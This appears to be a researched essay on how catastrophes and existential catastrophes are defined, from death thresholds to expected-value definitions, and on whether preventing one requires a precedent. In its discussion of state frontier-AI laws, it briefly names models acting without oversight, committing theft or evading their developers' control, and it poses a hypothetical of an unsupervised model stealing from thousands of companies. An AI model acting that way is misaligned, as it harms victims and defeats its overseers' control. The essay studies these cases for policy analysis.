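# How to define a catastrophe, and whether the case for preventing one needs a precedent

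## The question and the ideas it needs

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm across the world, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. Some measures that might prevent one are very expensive, and others would stop people from doing things they want to do. Opponents of such measures often argue that no such catastrophe has ever happened, that people have been predicting the end of the world for centuries, and that there is therefore no case for spending so much or restricting people to prevent one.

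The objection that human extinction has no precedent takes several forms in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). *Memetic Judo #1*, a web essay on how to answer the objection, addresses the everyday version, which is that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, so a new one deserves little belief. The essay treats this as a legitimate but weak argument by induction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the objection in insurance terms, arguing that human extinction has a historical frequency of zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction through AI to provide a probability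 for it, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess.

### Two claims in one objection

The everyday objection conflates two claims. The evidential claim is that the event is unlikely because nothing like it has happened. The practical claim is that nobody should take costly action against it until something like it has happened. Either claim can be true without the other, as the examples of a bridge and a drug show.

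Suppose a city puts up a new bridge to a design that hundreds of other cities have used for fifty years, under much the same traffic, without a single collapse. Here the evidential claim is true: a record that long is a good reason to think the new bridge will stand. The practical claim is false all the same. Engineers commonly make bridges strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they predict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and nobody thinks they should have waited for a collapse before paying for the extra steel. (The extra steel may be part of the reason the record is so clean.)

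Suppose no one has ever taken a new drug. It has harmed nobody, but we can't infer anything about its safety from that, because it has had no chance to harm anybody. So the evidential claim fails. But suppose also that the drug treats an illness that kills within months, and that the side effect doctors worry about is a liver inflammation that a weekly blood test would catch early. The liver heals once the patient stops taking the drug. A regulator could reasonably let patients have the drug, watch them closely, and restrict it only if cases appear. Waiting for the first case is sound policy for this side effect, even though the lack of cases so far isn't evidence that the drug is safe.

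Car air bags followed a partly similar course. Before their mass introduction around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many body weights, including those of infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries rarer and milder. They could do this because the first injuries left other people able to learn from them. After an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had), humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards, which is the central contrast in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical, grant that concrete evidence of such a threat may arrive too late.

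A more general reason why one claim can be true without the other is that acting on a statement can require less evidence than putting it in a science textbook. In science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the burden of proof falls on whoever says that a new effect exists, and scientists take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing something real. That balance can shift when a mistake has practical consequences. A mechanic who suspects a serious defect in an aircraft engine but can't confirm it has enough evidence to delay the flight, though far too little for a textbook. The decision is harder when the first toxicity tests on a new chemical are worrying but inconclusive. People disagree about how much evidence should trigger restrictions, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would be worse to restrict a safe chemical or to allow a harmful one.

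The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor qualify the practical claim. Before a government adopts a costly policy, they want a probability that someone can explain to the public. They accept one for asteroid impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. An essay in Lawfare replies that regulators in other fields have also struggled to put exact numbers on risks, and that only the most radical libertarian would wait for precise figures before addressing a catastrophic one. The two sides therefore disagree about how good a probability has to be before a government acts on it, and precautionary principles offer one family of answers. Neither side requires a precedent, meaning a past event of the same kind and at least the same scale.

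### Hazards, risks and kinds of ignorance

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations resource on disaster reduction, defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A geological fault is a hazard. How much harm it can do also depends on exposure (whether a city sits on top of it) and vulnerability (whether the buildings can withstand the shaking).

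The Stanford Encyclopedia lists five technical senses of *risk*, and two of them cause most of the confusion. In one, a risk is the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor puts a smoker's risk of a shortened life at 50%. In the other, a risk is that probability multiplied by the severity of the event, a usage that entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. "A yearly risk of 1%" uses the first sense. The word "yearly" matters because a risk that stays at 1% a year comes to a 63% chance over a century.

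Multiplying probability by severity gives an *expected value*: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take a plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 5,000 people. Its expected loss is five deaths a year, the same as that of a road on which exactly five people die every year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the relation as a product:

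expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if the event happens

The evidential claim, even where it is correct, concerns only the first factor.

A *base rate* is how often a given kind of event has happened, per year or per trial. If 10,000 water pumps of one model run for a year and 20 of them fail, the base rate is 0.2% a year. A new type of pump has no base rate of its own, so a buyer has to rely on what engineers expect of it or on the record of other pumps.

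Those other pumps are a *reference class*, the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to get a base rate. A car insurer might start with all drivers in the same city and then narrow the set by age or type of car. Choosing a reference class is harder for rarer events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left it, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before.

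The record of doomsday predictions similarly depends on which predictions are counted. Will Petillo, who contributed a passage to *Memetic Judo #1*, sets aside religious prophecies and keeps only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported. His list consists of Malthusian famine, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, and he judges all but the first to be real threats that human effort has so far averted or mostly averted. He listed these four cases from memory and admits that his verdicts are partly subjective. It is also hard to verify that a threat was averted, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had ignored the warning. Still, counting only expert warnings gives a very different base rate for a new prediction than counting every prophecy.

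Sometimes more than a base rate is missing. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. A city planning a sea wall for the year 2100 could face all three problems: competing models of the ice sheets, conflicting probabilities for each sea level, and disagreement over how many homes are worth the money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedent or even close analogy for estimating the probability that AI destroys humanity, and cites expert guesses from 0% to almost 100%.

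This kind of ignorance can shrink, but slowly. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count and compare drug injuries. Before these existed, patients were presumably suffering side effects that nobody counted.

### What an uneventful record can show

How much should a quiet past lower anyone's estimate of a danger? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer once the rival hypotheses are on the table. In its simplest form it works with odds:

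odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one of two hypotheses is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

Suppose one engineer thinks a dam has a 1% risk of a serious flood each year, another thinks the risk is 10%, and twenty years pass without a flood. If the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of twenty years without a flood is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.818, if the risk is 1%. It is 0.90 to the power of 20, or about 0.122, if the risk is 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.818 divided by 0.122, or roughly 6.7. An onlooker who began with even odds between the two views should now favour the 1% view by about 6.7 to 1, which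 is a probability of about 87%.

The onlooker's estimate for the coming year also falls. It starts at 5.5%, halfway between the engineers' figures, and is about 2.2% after the twenty quiet years, still about twice the more optimistic engineer's figure. The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who began by favouring the 10% view by nine to one would still give it a 57% probability after the same twenty years.

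The same record is nearly useless for telling small risks apart. The table shows the chance of seeing no event for each of three yearly risks.

| Years without an event | Yearly risk of 0.1% | Yearly risk of 1% | Yearly risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 0.003% |

After twenty years, the ratio between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 1% is only 1.2, so even odds barely move, though one danger is ten times the other. The absence of an event counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made the event likely by now. And if the dam opens next spring, the past twenty years count for nothing, since both engineers expected no flood from a dam that did not exist. (Where the event would have killed everyone who could keep the record, the calculation needs a further step, because nobody is ever around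 to see the other result.)

The rule also shows that a forecaster who takes the advice to start from zero literally could never learn of a danger from any evidence, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. An observed frequency of zero describes only the record so far. It is compatible with a yearly probability of one in a million or, if the record is short, of several per cent.

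The familiar slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to conflict with all this. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to a quarrel among Victorian geologists. In 1894 Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates, using rocks as anchors, had brought certain out-of-place boulders to England. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front? Thomas Sheppard answered in 1895 with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence, writing that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces all over the country, and that these were missing.

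Bell's argument is good by Bayes' rule because his opponents' theory made the traces very likely. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose analysis Brewer summarises, concludes that the slogan is strictly false but often close to true, because in many cases the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway. The standard warning is the coelacanth, a fish that palaeontologists thought had died out in the Cretaceous because later rocks held no fossils of it. In 1938 someone caught a live one near the coast of South Africa.

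Brewer thinks Sober's account is incomplete. Some geologists infer from missing rock types that plate tectonics started late, although traces from so long ago would rarely survive. Brewer defends the inference because it pushes geologists to test their assumptions about what erosion destroys. Brewer's point seems right as advice on what to investigate next, but it does not raise the likelihood ratio, so it gives no extra reason to infer that a danger is small from a lack of recorded catastrophes.

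### Where the line falls

Whether "it has never happened" is true depends on what counts as a precedent. A precedent has to match the predicted event in kind and in scale, and people can dispute both. The kind depends on the reference class. The scale depends on how much harm an event must do to count as a catastrophe, whether that harm is measured in deaths or in something harder to count. If the threshold is a pandemic that kills a million people, there are several precedents, including COVID-19, but there are none for human extinction.

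Much of the published argument is vague about what counts as a catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at how writers on AI use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and found that both sides blur the terms together. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe, seems to do the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". Two people who talk this way would have to agree on what they mean by a catastrophe before looking for a precedent. Otherwise, they could agree on every fact about past pandemics and wars and still disagree about whether a precedent exists, because one has a million deaths in mind and the other has human extinction in mind.

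## Catastrophe defined by deaths and damage

The simplest way to define a catastrophe is to set a threshold, so that an event counts as one once deaths or damage pass a stated figure. Database compilers, governments, insurers and philosophers have all written definitions of this kind. Their figures range from ten deaths or fewer to a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people today.

### From ten deaths to two billion

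EM-DAT, an international database of disasters since 1900, has one of the lowest thresholds. Under its *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if at least ten people died or went missing, at least 100 people were injured, made homeless or otherwise affected, or there was an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. Older events without figures can qualify if they were "the worst disaster in a country or region". These criteria stand in for a definition that is harder to measure. EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content* defines a disaster as a situation or event that "overwhelms local capacity", so that people need outside help. The database covers natural hazards and technological accidents but excludes conflict and terrorism, so it omits the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people.

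The United States has used an even lower threshold for some hazards. The Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment set a separate threshold for each hazard. A dam failure qualified if it killed at least one person. An earthquake, flood or hurricane had to cause about $100 million in direct economic losses, and contaminated food had to put at least 100 people in hospital and require a response from several states. Property Claim Services, which assigns catastrophes the serial numbers American insurers use to sort claims, generally looks for at least $25 million in insured property losses, spread over many policyholders and insurers.

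California, New York and Illinois have written a threshold of harm into their laws on frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025. The text in the legislation archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

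Either way, the harm has to arise from "a single incident", and the model must have contributed to it in one of three ways. It could have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could have acted without meaningful human oversight, either by carrying out a cyberattack or by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could have evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

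Summaries of the law often lose the words "serious injury". Fifty-one badly injured survivors and no deaths would be enough.

The legislature lowered the bill's threshold while considering it. In July 2025 the threshold was more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, put it at 50. This change widened the bill, while most of the others narrowed it to meet its opponents' concerns. No new finding about the size of AI disasters prompted the change, and either figure would have been a legislative choice.

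Other states have since followed California's choice, and Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026. Two law firms have compared the three states' definitions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as consistent with the other two, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical".

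The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* rates emergencies on a five-level scale, with "catastrophic" at the top. Its example figures for that level are more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or an economic cost in the tens of billions of pounds. The minimum number of deaths for each level is about five times that of the level below, so level 3 covers 41 to 200 deaths and level 4 covers 201 to 1,000. The 2025 edition gives the same figures.

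Officials also score harm to essential services, the environment, security and several other things, so a risk can count as catastrophic in Britain without killing a thousand people. The UK government published a new edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the failure of the water supply to the catastrophic level because further analysis pointed to much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

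All these thresholds are far too low for a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a rough scale. An event that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. Bostrom and Ćirković left the range in between vague, and wrote that a precise cut-off did not seem "needful at this stage".

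Bostrom and Ćirković offered 10 million deaths as a clear case of a global catastrophe, not as a minimum, though the passage is easy to misread that way. On their account, a disaster that killed one million people might or might not be a global catastrophe. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett's summary of the literature (2018) is closer to the original than that misreading, since it places the threshold somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths.

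Later authors have mostly meant something larger. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) set the threshold at the death of 10% of the human population, which would now be more than 800 million people. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions a looser version, an event that would "kill or seriously harm more than 10 percent of the human population", and adds that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. Atkinson (1999) required the death of 25% of the population.

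The US Congress set no numerical threshold in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act orders federal officials to assess threats including nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Officials can start that work without knowing exactly how many deaths amount to significant harm, but they would soon need a number if a benefit or a penalty depended on the definition.

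### The choices behind each number

A death threshold can be a fixed number or a share of a population. If the world held around 400 million people when the Black Death began, ten million deaths would have been about one person in 40. Today they would be about one in 800. A fixed number therefore becomes easier to reach as the population grows, although the survivors may find it easier to recover from. A fixed number can also exclude an event that kills much of a small population. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a commentary on the disaster database, gives the hypothetical example of a lightning strike that kills nine people in a village of 90. The village has lost a tenth of its people, the same share that some authors require for a global catastrophe, but EM-DAT will not list the event if nobody declares an emergency or calls for help from abroad. Using a share avoids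 this problem but requires choosing which population to measure. Even on the lower estimates, the Black Death killed a quarter of Europe's population, but it killed a much smaller share of the world's.

A threshold set as a share of the population also needs a time limit, because everybody eventually dies. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has asked about a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. That is harder to reach than the death of 10% of humanity, because the population is otherwise growing. The world has about 8.2 billion people and gains roughly 70 million a year. If a disaster killed 820 million people over five years, and births and other deaths carried on as before, the population would end up about 470 million lower, a fall of less than 6%.

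Definitions also differ over which deaths to count. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 register, counts deaths "directly attributable to the incident". California's test is whether a model "materially contributed", which could include less direct deaths. The difference is large in a pandemic. For 2020 and 2021, governments reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19, while the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in normal years. The larger figure includes people whose infection no one recorded and people who died of something else because the hospitals were full.

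When a definition has one figure for deaths and another for financial damage, dividing the damage by the deaths gives a rough exchange rate. For Bostrom and Ćirković, it is $1 million per death at both ends of their scale. At the bottom of the British catastrophic level, it is about £10 million. California's SB 53 uses $1 billion and 50 people, which gives $20 million per death or serious injury. The rate was $10 million in the bill's July draft, and it doubled when legislators halved the number of people but kept the dollar figure. They probably didn't intend to set a value on a life. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently valued each prevented death at a little over $13 million when assessing safety rules.

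Meeting either California condition is enough, but harms that fall short of both can't be combined, so an incident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property would not qualify. Some financial losses don't count either. The committee's September analysis lists an exemption for a fall in the value of shares. Inflation will also gradually lower the $1 billion threshold in real terms unless legislators raise it, because the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

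Whether the harm has to come all at once can matter more than the threshold for deaths or damage. In July 2025 the California bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September it covered only harm from "a single incident". If a model with no human overseeing it stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies over a year, the total would be $2 billion. The July wording would plainly have covered this, but under the final wording a court might have to decide whether 10,000 thefts are one incident.

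The British register has the same gap on a larger scale, and the gap is deliberate. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. The government handles chronic risks, which do their damage gradually, through a separate process. One chronic risk is antimicrobial resistance, the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure, which causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK according to the 2023 register. A single event that killed that many people would exceed the register's catastrophic threshold for deaths seven times over.

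### Five disasters measured against the definitions

The estimates below, together with rough figures for the world population at the time, are enough to test five well-known disasters.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 25 to 50 million in Europe | 6% to 13% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17 to 100 million, most often put at 50 million | 1% to 6% |
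| COVID-19, from 2020 | 7 million reported, perhaps 15 to 30 million excess deaths | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | About 228,000 | 0.004% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, with later projections of 4,000 to 16,000 | Under 0.001% |

The medieval figures are the least reliable. Nobody counted the dead across the continent, and the share killed depends on a guess about the world population. Including deaths in the Middle East and North Africa would raise that share. However, Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) studied ancient pollen from 261 sites in Europe and found that farming continued or expanded in some regions, which is hard to reconcile with the highest estimates for the whole continent.

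The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll is about future deaths. Two workers died from the explosion and 28 people died from radiation sickness within about four months. The rest of the toll is mostly projected cancer deaths, which are too few to detect among the millions of cancers from other causes. The lower projection, from a group of United Nations agencies, covers the most exposed people, while the upper one, by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006), covers Europe up to 2065.

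The next table applies the thresholds only to the size of the harm, leaving aside EM-DAT's 1900 start date and the AI laws' requirement that a frontier model was involved. The British column uses deaths alone.

| Event | EM-DAT (10 deaths) | State AI laws (50 people or $1 billion) | UK top level (over 1,000 deaths) | Bostrom and Ćirković | 10% of humanity dead | 25% of humanity dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
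| Black Death | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| 1918 influenza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on excess deaths | No | No |
| 2004 tsunami | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided | No | No |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided, on cost | No | No |

The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, but it gets a "no" in the British column because British officials score mainly domestic effects, even when the event happens abroad. About 150 of the dead were British, which on deaths alone is level 3, "moderate". On Bostrom and Ćirković's scale, the tsunami falls in the range they left vague. Someone could also object that it was a regional disaster, though it killed people in more than a dozen countries.

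Chernobyl passes the AI laws' test on injuries and property damage. It caused fewer than 50 immediate deaths, but 134 people developed acute radiation sickness, and property losses went far beyond $1 billion because the authorities had to abandon a whole city. Its result in the British column again depends on geography, since the accident caused no known direct deaths in the UK. The 2025 register still puts a worst-case release of radiation from a foreign nuclear site at the catastrophic level, because officials score a worse scenario than the one that happened and look at more than deaths.

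COVID-19 shows how much depends on the method of counting. On reported deaths, about 7 million, it lies in Bostrom and Ćirković's undecided range. On excess deaths it is a clear global catastrophe. (It may also pass on cost. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, though some of the margin over $10 trillion is inflation since 2008.)

The 1918 influenza fails the 10% test even on the highest estimate of deaths. It could pass under the looser wording that the Global Challenges Foundation mentions, "kill or seriously harm", because the virus infected around 500 million people, more than a quarter of everyone then alive, though most recovered. That wording doesn't specify whether any bad fever counts as serious harm or only one that leaves lasting damage.

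None of the five comes near 25%, and only the Black Death might reach 10%. A short time window could rule it out as well. The Black Death took about seven years to cross Europe and the lands around the Mediterranean, so some of its deaths would fall outside any five-year period.

### What each line is for

The thresholds differ so much because they serve different purposes. EM-DAT exists mainly to support humanitarian action and to help agencies decide which places most need preparation. A low threshold suits that purpose because even a flood that kills twelve people can be a reason to improve drainage. As PreventionWeb's commentary points out, the database still misses small, frequent disasters, which can do more harm in total than the large ones it includes. Leaders also sometimes avoid declaring an emergency because it would make them look incompetent. Anyone counting disasters over a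 century also has to allow for changes in who could declare an emergency and who was likely to report one.

Insurers are concerned more narrowly with events that produce many claims at once, so their threshold for a catastrophe takes little account of deaths. A company that routinely covers a thousand house fires spread over a thousand nights can run short of money if they all happen on the same night.

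The British register is for people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and charities. They need to know how many hospital beds or generators a bad scenario would require, and a five-point scale lets them compare a heatwave with a cyberattack. The scale would be of little use to them if its top level began at 800 million deaths, more than ten times the UK's population.

The AI laws use the threshold to define which dangers companies must assess. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the models they use internally. These duties apply before anyone has died. Developers must also report some incidents with far fewer than 50 casualties. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt as a result, the developer must report this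 "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins.

Researchers use the 10% threshold to direct attention away from smaller, more familiar problems. They want a category small enough to study as a group and limited to events too large for any single country to cope with. California's threshold would not suit them because it would include ordinary train crashes. But under the 10% threshold, a developer in California who foresaw 100 million deaths would not have to assess them as a catastrophic risk.

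Whether a predicted catastrophe has a precedent depends partly on how large a catastrophe must be. At the scale in the state AI laws, precedents are easy to find. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage, ten times California's figure, without any frontier model. At that scale, the objection that an AI catastrophe would be unprecedented has to be about its cause rather than its size. Deaths of 10% of humanity are harder to match. Among these five disasters, only the Black Death comes close, and the figures for it are uncertain.

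## Catastrophe defined by permanent loss

Some philosophers define the worst catastrophes by what humanity could never get back, because a death toll doesn't show whether the survivors will recover. They call these existential catastrophes. Europe's population eventually grew back after the Black Death, but a disaster that killed fewer people could be worse in the long run if its effects were permanent.

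### Recovery as the dividing line

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. People can recover from an *endurable* harm or find ways to live with it, while a *terminal* harm kills or permanently cripples its victims. He arranged these categories in a grid and gave examples for all but one box.

| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
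|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A country or people | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | (existential risks) |

He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The world wars and the Black Death do not meet this standard. Bostrom called even the worst of such events "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because in his view they had not settled humanity's long-term fate. He also considered a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years endurable, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so moved planetary-scale violence into a lesser category.

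Bostrom wanted a separate category for existential risks mainly because humanity can't learn to manage them by trial and error. He also suspected that people would take them too lightly because nobody had ever witnessed such a disaster. If he was right, the lack of a precedent partly explains why people find the warnings hard to believe, whether or not they are true.

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early or to destroy, drastically and for good, its potential to develop in desirable ways. He tied that potential to *technological maturity*, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Humanity could die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it, reach it in a badly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin itself.

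In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete, such as a collapse of civilisation with only a remote chance of recovery, and he leaves the threshold vague. A post for Convergence Analysis suggests referring to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, because readers might take "destruction" alone to mean the loss of all of it.

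On Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster at the time. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do the child lasting harm. Similarly, a world that gave up technological progress for good might have lost most of its potential on an otherwise ordinary day. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come long before the worst of the harm.

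### Extinction and actual loss

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests these definitions and several others against awkward cases. She begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the heat death of the universe leaves no usable energy to support life. An extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction.

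The word "human" is also a problem. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if our descendants evolved into a different species or if other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling took our place. It also wouldn't matter if they had all moved to other planets. Her improved definition is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

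Even this leaves out some of the outcomes that worry people most. A nuclear war might permanently reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover had already done the worst of the damage.

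One way to include such cases is to define an existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much worse things would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This comparison leaves out anything that doesn't depend on us, such as the happiness of distant aliens.

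Under this definition, people may have to wait a very long time to find out whether something was an existential catastrophe. Suppose a government uses AI to seize control of the world and looks set to stay. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts forever, but not if it collapses after eighty years and humanity recovers. People living under the regime couldn't be certain which would happen, though they could reasonably say the takeover was *probably* an existential catastrophe. Anyone who saw it coming would still have had strong reason to prevent it.

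A stranger problem arises when small causes have enormous effects. Suppose you help someone across a road. The slight delay changes when that person's children are conceived, and so which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent tyranny. Judged by its results, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little odd but possibly harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the tyranny, and refusing to help was just as likely to cause one, so the example gives you no reason to refuse.

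If the definition counted only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the 2004 tsunami, it would rule out the road crossing but also the standard examples, because most of the loss from extinction or a permanent tyranny is spread across the whole future. Greaves considers requiring a reasonably predictable route from the event to the loss, and points out that it might then be simpler to define the catastrophe by expected value.

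### Expected loss

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed such a definition: "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". What matters is how far the event worsens humanity's prospects, even if things later turn out well. In the more exact form that Greaves gives it, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

expected value now − expected value given the event > α × (expected value now − expected value given immediate extinction)

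Here α (alpha) is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

For example, suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 now and would be 0 if humanity went extinct immediately. Suppose also that a world dictatorship would be no better than extinction if it lasted, and that overthrowing it would restore the full 100. If there is a 1% chance of overthrowing it, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, a 99% loss that counts as an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. If the chance is 40%, the loss is 60%, which counts only at the 50% threshold. If the chance is 70%, the loss is 30%, which doesn't count at either threshold.

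Cotton-Barratt and Ord designed their definition to cover regimes that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, which Bostrom's wording handles badly. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, Bostrom's definition omits the kind of event that people should try hardest to avoid. If it does count and humanity then escapes, the "permanent" loss was temporary. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which uses expected value, the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the escape was its opposite, an *existential eucatastrophe*, because it raised expected value from 1 back to 100. If humanity instead loses its last chance of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe, because expected value falls from 1 to 0.

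An expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. Only the rulers' inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, yet it seems wrong to call the discovery a catastrophe, since the catastrophe was the takeover. If we revise probabilities by Bayes' rule, the discovery wrongly qualifies as a catastrophe, because people who find strong evidence of a permanent dictatorship very probably live under one.

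Greaves therefore prefers *counterfactual imaging*, which means evaluating the discovery by what it would cause. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery does no damage of this kind. Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change. Cutting emissions lowers the risk, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions shows only that the risk was lower than people had feared.

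Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever actually happens always had an objective probability of 1, and no event could change that. The definition would have to use the kind of chance people mean when they talk about coin tosses or political crises. Greaves thinks this could work, but it is unclear which theory of human affairs the chances should come from.

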